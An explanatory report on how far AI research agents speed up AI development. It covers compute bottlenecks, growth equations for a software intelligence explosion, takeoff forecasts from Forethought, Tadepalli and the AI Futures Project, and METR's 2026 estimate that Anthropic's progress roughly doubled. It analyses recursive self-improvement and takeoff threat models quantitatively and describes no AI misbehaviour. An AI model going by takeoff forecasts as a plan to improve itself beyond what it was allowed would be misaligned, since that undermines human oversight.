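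### What researchers expected in 2024

In March 2024, before companies had useful research agents, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine a company with 30 digital copies of every employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which is 900 times as much labour. The copies ran on their own chips, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

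Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. One said compute already held back their work, because there was a backlog of experiments to run. The table gives their estimates of the overall pace of AI progress, calculated from the number of years they thought the company would save. It also gives their estimates of how much four improvements would speed up experiments. Most of the figures for better priorities refer to whole projects.

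| Researcher | Overall pace | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs | about the same as from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively" | very little |
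| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% | 5% |

Forethought summarises the overall estimates as a 2- to 20-fold increase in pace. If 900 times the labour doubles the pace, α is about 0.10, and if it raises the pace 20-fold, α is about 0.44. Both are below Greenblatt's 0.55, which would give a 42-fold increase. The comparison is loose because the researchers were estimating all AI progress, including gains from larger training runs. Also, 30 copies of one person would duplicate some of each other's work.

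The researchers disagreed most about whether people already run experiments well. Researcher 3 thought better priorities alone could make a project 10 to 100 times faster, while researcher 5 expected a 5% speedup. All five researchers came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

In the same month, Dwarkesh Patel asked Douglas on his podcast how much more effective he would be with ten times the chips for his experiments. Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would go about five times as fast. That implies an exponent of ln 5 ÷ ln 10, or 0.70, though Patel called it an elasticity of 0.5. If the exponents for labour and compute sum to 1, the labour exponent α is 0.30, and ten times the labour would only double the pace. Douglas was speaking off the cuff about a whole programme, which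 would also have used some of the extra chips for larger training runs.

Douglas also asked why Google, with roughly 180,000 employees, couldn't put thousands more of them to work on Gemini. He answered that the programme lacked compute and good judgement about what to try more than it lacked engineers. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic said on the same episode that his own team, which worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), badly needed more engineers. Which resource is scarcest therefore seems to depend on the kind of research.

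These are guesses about a situation that none of the speakers had experienced. By September 2026, OpenAI had thousands of agent sessions to observe, and it still described compute as a limit on its research that might matter more over time. The number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, which gives no sign that the agents have run out of experiments. But The Rundown AI notes that the agents' part in that record is hard to isolate because OpenAI's compute was also growing.

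### Savings that agents have already made

Agents can weaken the bottleneck by getting more out of each chip-hour. The best evidence is about choosing experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.5 cut GPU time by a factor of 2.3. If a whole company could match that saving, this would in effect multiply its experiment compute by 2.3, making progress about 45% faster at an α of 0.55. But the test used only small problems, so it didn't show whether the model could predict what would work at a much larger scale.

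Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The result doesn't show how much compute the better choices saved.

Agents have also made code faster. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with autonomously making several improvements to its inference software, which let the same hardware serve more tokens. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of a language model by 1%. Such savings free chips for experiments, but some have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at 50% efficiency, so it can never become more than twice as fast.

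There is less evidence that agents save compute by catching bugs or stopping bad runs. OpenAI's agents now do some troubleshooting and are good at monitoring runs, so they probably spot some failing ones early. OpenAI has not published how many chip-hours this saves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own test reports show that their models often fail at complex debugging. The savings may also be smaller than they sound, because several of Forethought's interviewees said companies already remove most bugs in small trial runs before starting a large one.

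Nobody appears to have shown that agents can replace large experiments with small ones. Researchers already do this by fitting a curve to the results of a series of small models and using it to predict the performance of a large one. To save more compute than researchers already do, agents would have to know when to trust such a curve, and no published test measures whether they can.

Companies short of compute could also use some of their agents to earn money to buy more chips, and one interviewee expected them to do so. Compute therefore can't be assumed to stay fixed in the longer run.

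### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Davidson considers limited compute the best objection to what he calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. He still expects that limited compute would not stop such an explosion in its early stages, and he thinks estimates of σ from other industries exaggerate the problem.

Those estimates usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two. Large numbers of agents could raise a company's ratio by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, while agents could become smarter and faster as well. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher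 instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times.

Businesses also adapt over time to whatever they have in abundance. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well with its existing machines, but its owners can redesign the work over the years. Estimates of σ are therefore higher over longer periods, and Davidson thinks fast agents could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They might shift to work that needs few large experiments, such as improving the tools and instructions for existing models. He argues that only one approach would need to succeed. However, the speed of reorganisation is a guess, and if the new way of working needs testing, the agents would have to wait for those experiments too.

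Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Software progress would then keep increasing the number of experiments the company can run, even with a fixed stock of chips.

In Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model, when training becomes twice as efficient, the company can also train a more capable frontier model with the same chips. If only experiments close to that frontier teach researchers anything new, the company can't run any more of them than before.

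Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn enough from experiments that use a shrinking share of the company's compute. He also notes that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. Software progress didn't slow, as it should have if those experiments were the bottleneck.

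This is strong evidence against an extreme bottleneck, but the companies' training runs grew throughout that decade, and some of the software progress may have depended on that growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that better pre-training algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. If some improvements help only in larger models, past progress is a poor guide to what agents could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

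Davidson's other main argument starts from the ceiling on how much faster software could improve if a company had an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers but only today's chips. Based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With equal weights on labour and compute, a ceiling of about 30 corresponds to a σ of 0.83, so he concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. He acknowledges that a sceptic could instead accept a low ceiling.

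Forethought's interviews with five researchers don't settle whether too little experiment compute holds the agents back. With 900 times the labour, the same compute and equal weights on the two, progress would be about 5 times as fast if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, took its manufacturing value. It would be about 10 times as fast if σ were 0.83 and 30 times as fast if σ were 1. The researchers' answers range from below 5 times to above 10 times, and all are below 30 times.

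Within Davidson's preferred range, the exact value of σ makes little difference at first but a large one as labour grows. Ten times the labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 1. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 or 32 times as fast, and with 100,000 times, 20 or 316 times as fast. Scarce compute might therefore have little visible effect on a company's progress while its agents add the equivalent of a few times its staff, but still firmly limit it later.

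In a rough 2025 research note, Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, though he calls the numbers very tentative. He defines such an explosion as an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (the combined effect of chips and better software) in under a year, without more hardware.

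## How agent compute feeds back into faster software progress

Better software lets a company do more research with the same chips, but improvements also get harder to find. Progress speeds up if the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty, and slows down if it falls short.

### The growth equation

Let S stand for the level of a company's software, measured by how much the company can do with each chip. When S doubles, half as many chips can do the same work. The growth rate of S, written g, depends on research labour L and experiment compute E:

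g ∝ (L^α × E^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

The expression in brackets is the Cobb-Douglas function, with α as the labour exponent. The parallelisation penalty λ reduces the benefit of a larger research effort, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 0.4, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 24% unless the company increases its research effort.

The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β. Each time cumulative research input doubles, S doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling the input quadruples S.

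Now suppose that agents do all the research labour and that the company has a fixed number of chips, of which a fixed share runs agents. If each doubling of S also doubles the labour those chips supply, L is proportional to S and the equation becomes:

g ∝ S^(αλ−β)

Progress speeds up only if αλ > β, or equivalently αr > 1, where r = λ/β. With α at 0.55, r has to be above about 1.82.

This version assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. If it does reduce it, at the same rate as S grows, then effective experiment compute grows in proportion to S. In that case g ∝ S^(λ−β), and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

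The table compares the two assumptions for λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, which gives r = 2. The first doubling of S takes six months in both columns.

| | Only agents get cheaper | Agents and experiments both get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of S | +3% | +32% |
| Time for the second doubling | 5.8 months | 4.5 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 53 months | 23 months |

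At a constant growth rate, ten doublings would take 60 months. A company whose experiments still need as much compute as before therefore gains little from the feedback loop, even though r is well above 1.

In a Cobb-Douglas function, σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute, is 1. Whitfill and Wu also derived the conditions for explosive growth at other values of σ, again with a fixed amount of experiment compute. If σ is above 1, labour can replace experiments, so an r above 1 is enough. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires a negative β, meaning progress would have to get easier as software improves. They find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused explosive growth without AI.

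That condition describes the long run, and a σ just below 1 still allows a period of acceleration. As labour grows, adding more of it helps less, so α falls. If σ is 0.83 and α starts at 0.55, ten times the labour lowers α to 0.43 and a thousand times lowers it to 0.23. The r needed for acceleration then rises from 1.8 to 2.3 and 4.4. At a company with an r of 2, software progress would speed up slightly at first and begin to slow down before agents had multiplied the company's labour tenfold.

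### Why moving chips is a one-time gain

A company can also speed up research by moving chips from serving customers to R&D. Suppose half of its chips serve customers and it moves all of those to R&D, so that agents and experiments each get twice as many chips. With λ at 0.8, software progress becomes 74% faster. The company can do this only once, because it then has no customer chips left to move.

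Software improvements make each chip do more without reallocating any chips, so they can happen repeatedly. With the values in the table, two doublings of S raise the growth rate by the same 74% if experiments also need less compute. If only agents need less compute, the same gain takes twenty doublings, or a millionfold improvement in software.

The same applies to a rising agent share within R&D. If agents do all the research labour, ten times as many agent chips make progress about 2.75 times as fast, provided the extra chips aren't taken from experiments. The speedup stops growing when the agents' share stops rising. If αr is below 1, part of the speedup then fades, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner.

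OpenAI's rapid growth in agent use during 2026 is therefore not evidence of a strong feedback loop, even if it sped up the company's research considerably. Better evidence would be progress that kept speeding up while the number of chips and the share given to each use stayed the same.

### Cheaper agents, better agents and cheaper experiments

The equation represents software as a single number, but different improvements help research in different ways. Faster inference code lets the company run more copies of its existing agents. A more capable model lets agents take over tasks that people had to do before. A more efficient training method reduces the compute that experiments need, at least when the experiments don't have to grow with the company's largest models.

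Running more copies of an agent doesn't always make up for a lack of ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI criticises growth models that measure all research labour on one scale. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

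An improvement can also affect only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a process with two necessary steps, each using half of the compute. If agents cut the compute needed for one step by 90%, the total falls by only 45%. No improvement to that step alone can cut the original total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while agents work on the parts that suit them, then slows because the other parts now take most of the compute. They expect the biggest gains where checking results takes few resources, as with inference code, and smaller ones in the design of new model architectures.

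### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model describes AI research as a large number of tasks, all of them necessary. Agents can do some of the tasks, and people have to do the rest. He defines capability as the share of tasks that agents can do, and efficiency as the work they do on those tasks per unit of compute. He holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed and asks whether progress can keep speeding up.

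Two elasticities describe how agents improve. When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, the work agents do per unit of compute rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Sustained acceleration requires both of these conditions:

efficiency returns: λη ÷ β > 1

capability returns: λμ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β) > 1

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, rather than how easily labour can replace experiment compute. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

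If agents become cheaper without learning new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. Under Tadepalli's formula for this limit, an unlimited number of agents that can do half of the tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold. If they can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold.

If agents learn new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same amount of agent labour has to cover more of the research. Output can then never exceed what the people and the existing agents could produce by working on everything together. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because nothing else in his model increases the supply of automated researchers.

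One estimate of the efficiency returns divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year and staff by about 2.4, which gives 1.07.

Nobody outside the companies has a list of which research tasks agents can do, so he estimated capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. He fitted a curve to the human completion times of 96 METR tasks. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46% of its growth to software rather than additional training compute. From these figures, he calculated capability returns of 3.45.

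Both central estimates are above 1, though the efficiency estimate only just. Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the plausible range of each input:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges he chose to span weak and conflicting evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the draws.

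The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Sustained acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. One source infers from the prices of open models that the compute needed for a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year. Another counts only training improvements that work equally well at every scale, and finds efficiency growth of about 9% a year.

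The capability estimate may be less reliable than it looks, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, while research also includes work such as choosing which question to study. An agent that can complete a two-day programming task may not be able to do two days of that other work.

Tadepalli acknowledges that experiment compute "appears nowhere in the model", where the only compute runs agents. This omission matters a lot because the efficiency returns are so close to 1. If experiment compute is fixed and α is 0.55, returns (r) of 1.07 give an αr of 0.59, which is far too low for acceleration.

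His measure of research input also leaves out experiments and counts only staff. Experiment compute probably grew faster than staff. If experiment compute tripled each year and had a weight of 0.45, total research input grew about 2.6-fold a year, and the efficiency returns drop to 0.95. Progress would then slow down even if experiments, like agents, came to need less compute.

### Estimates of r

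Researchers usually estimate r from the history of a field where they can measure both progress and research effort. Tadepalli lists the main results alongside his own. The two right-hand columns use a λ of 0.8 and an α of 0.55. The first is for the case where only agents get cheaper, and the second is for the case where experiments do too.

| Source | Evidence | r (range) | Change in growth rate per doubling of S, agents only | Agents and experiments |
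|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | −30% | −11% |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Several measures of AI efficiency | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | −19% | +4% |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | −15% | +10% |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | −13% | +12% |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | +1% | +30% |
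| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several areas of software | 1 to 4 | −22% to +18% | 0% to +52% |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the one for language models is above 1.82. The disagreement over whether the loop can sustain itself is therefore largely about whether the compute needed for experiments will fall as fast as the compute needed to run agents. Most of the estimates imply a modest acceleration if it does and a slowdown if it doesn't.

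The ranges in both columns are wide enough to change the answer. Language models again have the only estimate whose whole range lies above 1. That estimate deserves more weight than the one for chess because language models run the agents, but it is based on a shorter history.

All the figures come from periods in which companies also trained increasingly large models, so r could be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and others that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 depended on scale, and only the remaining factor of 2.6 did not.

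Most of these estimates also measure how little compute a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. They miss improvements that let a system do something new with the same compute, so r could be higher than the values in the table.

### Training delays and a growing supply of chips

The equation assumes that agents benefit from an improvement at once, but better training methods reach them only with the next model.

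Suppose each training improvement takes three months to reach the agents. If S doubles every six months, the agents always run on software about 71% as good as the best the company knows how to make. With the same values of α and λ, the delay slows progress by 14%. If S doubles every month, the agents' software is only an eighth as good as the best, and the delay slows progress by 60%.

The delay from training each new model doesn't change the r needed for acceleration, but it holds progress back more as the pace increases. A company could shorten the delay by updating an existing model instead of training one from scratch, though some improvements can't be added to a finished model.

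Growth in the number of chips works in the other direction. It gives the company more agents and more experiments every year, whether or not r is high enough for the loop to sustain itself. If research inputs grow at a steady rate and agents do none of the labour, software progress settles at r times that rate. If agents do all of the labour, it settles at a higher rate:

growth rate of S = r × growth rate of chips ÷ (1 − αr)

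This holds only if αr is below 1. Suppose r is 1.2, α is 0.55 and chips triple every year. Without agents, and with staff also tripling, S doubles about 1.9 times a year. With agents it eventually doubles about 5.6 times a year. Progress speeds up gradually from the slower rate, taking about 19 months to become twice as fast.

So AI progress could become about three times as fast without becoming self-sustaining. It would slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing, whereas a company with an αr above 1 could keep accelerating with the chips it had. An outsider might find it hard to tell the two situations apart for a few years.

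The supply of chips also depends partly on software progress, because better models bring in more revenue to pay for chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in a fuller version of their model, in which acceleration can sustain itself even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They expect the second loop to work more slowly than the software loop, and they haven't estimated its strength. Investors rather than customers still fund much of AI companies' spending, so the loop's speed also depends on what investors expect.

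METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses an 8-parameter model to estimate how much a growing supply of chips could advance AI research. It assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. In most simulations, AI efficiency rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million by 2035, and research output by a factor of 300 to 3,000. These gains don't require AI with better research judgement than any person, which faster forecasts often depend on.

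### Forethought's takeoff estimates

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden ask how far and how fast software could improve once AI can do all AI research, if compute stays fixed. The answer depends on how much the new AI initially speeds up research, on r, and on how far software is from its physical limits.

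In their model, software progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the growth equation, this means that the compute needed for an experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an agent. With their central r of 1.2 and a λ of 0.8, the growth rate rises by about 10% with each doubling of S. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would take about 41 months, compared with 60 at a constant growth rate. Much of the speed in such a scenario therefore has to come from the initial boost when AI takes over the research, and less from the later acceleration.

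Davidson and Houlden assume that returns to research fall as software approaches its limits, so progress eventually slows whatever the initial value of r. The distance to those limits determines how many doublings are possible.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers all technology, not just AI software. It combines smarter models, cheaper models and more chips into a single measure of AI's thinking capacity, and estimates that this was growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. It concludes that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It predicts the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research seems to belong partly to both groups, because it is computer science but depends on expensive experiments.

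### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the group's earlier timeline model treated labour as the only input to software progress. Adding experiment compute moved the forecast date for superhuman coding about a year later. The group had also not properly accounted for ideas getting harder to find, and had overestimated how much early AI would help. Correcting both mistakes moved the date about two more years later.

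In the new model, fixed shares of compute go to training, experiments and automated coders. The elasticity of substitution between coding labour and experiment compute is about 0.87, so a shortage of experiment compute eventually limits what automated coders can contribute.

Takeoff has three stages in the model. First, AI automates coding to the point where it can replace a project's whole coding staff using 5% of the project's compute. It then improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from their results, until it matches the best human researcher. After that, AI does all the research and continues to improve itself.

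Research taste is the main cause of fast takeoffs in the model. Better taste gets more out of each experiment the company already runs, whereas extra coders need more experiments to be useful. In the growth equation, taste multiplies the whole expression in brackets, not only L. If taste rises in proportion to S^m and m is greater than β, progress can accelerate even with fixed numbers of chips, coders and experiments.

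With the group's median values, if only taste improves, each doubling of the speedup that AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the last. But the values are very uncertain, and the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, each doubling takes at most 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is roughly the median rate in the AI 2027 forecast.

These figures leave out growth in the number of chips. The full model includes it, so takeoff can continue at a moderate speed even when taste alone isn't enough.

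Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, compared the model's results with his own judgement. Both columns give the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within the time shown. (In the model, superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at almost all mental work.)

| Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's values | Lifland's own estimate |
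|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's own estimates are higher, partly because the model leaves out two effects. Companies with a great deal of agent labour might move to research that needs fewer experiments, and AI could also speed up chip design and production. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo also expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, but he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when AI will automate coding. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about individual parameter values.

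The evidence on research taste is thin. The group estimated how quickly AI's taste improves from how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures, not from tests of research decisions. Nobody knows whether a system far better than the best human researcher would choose much better experiments, or whether an experiment's success is partly unpredictable.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

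The takeoff models start from AI that does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop as it was in 2026, when people still did much of the work, and found it "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. By their measure, the loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

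To estimate how better software affects capability, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software gains have the same effect as additional compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. Models gain about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points when it doubles.

The remaining quantity is how much research effort rises when models gain one ECI point. For the product to exceed 1, this increase must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive.

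ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

Suppose researchers find a way to make software 10% more efficient. The next model gains about 0.6 points, which raises research effort by about 5.5%. In the long run, that makes software another 5.5% more efficient. The following round adds about 3%, and so on. Together, the rounds produce a gain of about 24%, more than double the original improvement. But each round is smaller than the last, so progress doesn't keep accelerating unless something else drives it.

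Research effort would have had to grow nearly twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. It probably grew well below fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's staff very likely overestimated their gains, and working faster doesn't give staff more compute for experiments. With α at 0.55, staff who work four times as fast raise research effort by a factor of only 2.1. Research effort then grows about 5% per ECI point, and the product falls to 0.31.

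A newer estimate of efficiency growth could make the loop look stronger. The figure of threefold growth a year is a 2024 estimate that covers only pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year from all improvements together. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. But research effort has probably also grown faster since companies began using agents heavily, which would raise the threshold again.

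The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and AI's usefulness for research probably didn't rise evenly in that time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they think the loop is getting stronger. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 15%, just enough to reach the threshold. To find out whether the gain per point is rising, a company would have to measure how much each new model adds to its research.

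## How much the agents have sped up Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, METR, an outside organization, used access to Anthropic's unreleased models and internal records to compare the company's rate of progress with its rate before agents became useful. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. OpenAI has had no such assessment, and the only evidence is the company's own figures on agent use, experiments and staff opinion.

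### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its public account of the work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The effort equalled about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's news post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

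The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, estimates of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, headcounts, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews. It also includes Anthropic's spending on agent inference over time, which would show how much compute its agents use but is not public.

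Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers where they depended on removed information. But nobody outside the two organisations can check the central estimate, and METR's staff wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

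Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team disagreed internally, and thezvi notes that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

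### The rise on Anthropic's index

The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, the scores now rise about as much in one year as they used to in two.

METR dated each model by the day most of Anthropic's staff could use it, so it could place released and unreleased models on one timeline. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of about 1.7 in the system card, the technical document published with Claude Haiku 5.5. Adding newer, unreleased models raised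 the figure to 1.9.

The newer models kept improving at the faster pace, which makes it more likely that Anthropic's progress has sped up lastingly. The results from the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

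When METR included models from all developers, it got an acceleration of 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the difference. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, the true acceleration could be smaller or larger, depending on which of them were furthest off.

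Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. Suppose its index rose by 10 points a year in that period, but a company in its position would normally have gained 12. A later rate of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate but only 1.6 times the normal one. Some of the measured acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up. Agents could have helped with that, but it might not continue.

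The tests could overstate or understate progress. Anthropic's models now get most of the questions right on many of them, so the scores are a weaker measure of how much better a new model is. Tests with gradable answers also favour the work that reinforcement learning improves most easily. A company could double its progress on such tasks and gain much less on research that takes months to judge. But METR saw signs that the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

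### How much of the acceleration came from AI

An acceleration on the index could come from larger training runs, more staff, a lucky streak of ideas or better agents. METR was confident in ruling out larger training runs, because training compute kept growing but no faster than before.

AI seems to have become the main cause of the acceleration only gradually, and other factors probably played a large part when the steeper rise began in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October 2026 METR put AI's share at about 80%, a figure METR called very uncertain. The staff METR interviewed disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

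If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That treats the increase as a sum. Causes that multiply each other, as in the Cobb-Douglas function, have to be divided on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 from AI

2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 from everything else

The product of the two is 2. The difference between 1.74 and 1.8 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in both the doubling and the 80%.

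Staff told METR that most of this help came from researchers working with AI and little from agents working alone, though they described early signs that agents were contributing more independently to model training. So the acceleration does not show what would happen if agents could do all the research, the situation most takeoff models describe.

METR also found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly limit progress in the next twelve months. This is only weak evidence in the dispute over σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute, because Anthropic's stock of chips was growing fast enough that experiments might not stop its progress even if σ were low. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it had little confidence in its final view. Anthropic removed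 the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR's doubts were about experiments or something else.

### Tadepalli's objection

Karthik Tadepalli criticised the 80% figure on 28 November 2026, citing experiment compute, which his model of the intelligence explosion left out. He argued that when researchers become more productive, their company has a reason to buy more chips for them. Part of the acceleration that METR credited to AI would then come from those chips.

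His reasoning follows from the Cobb-Douglas function with Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Suppose AI makes every researcher K times as productive. Each experiment is now worth more, because the company has more labour to design it and learn from it. If chips cost the same as before and faster progress is worth as much as before, the company should buy more R&D compute until it has K times as much. The rate of progress becomes:

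K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of that gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applied these shares to METR's 80%:

0.55 × 80% = 44% from AI

0.45 × 80% = 36% from compute

The remaining 20% still comes from causes unrelated to AI. With METR's doubling, AI's contribution falls from a factor of 1.74 to 2^0.44, or about 1.36.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The 80% figure is the share of the acceleration that would not have happened without AI, assuming Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive. The 44% figure is how much AI would have contributed if Anthropic's compute had stayed on its old path. A forecast of whether software progress can speed itself up with a fixed stock of chips should use the 44% figure.

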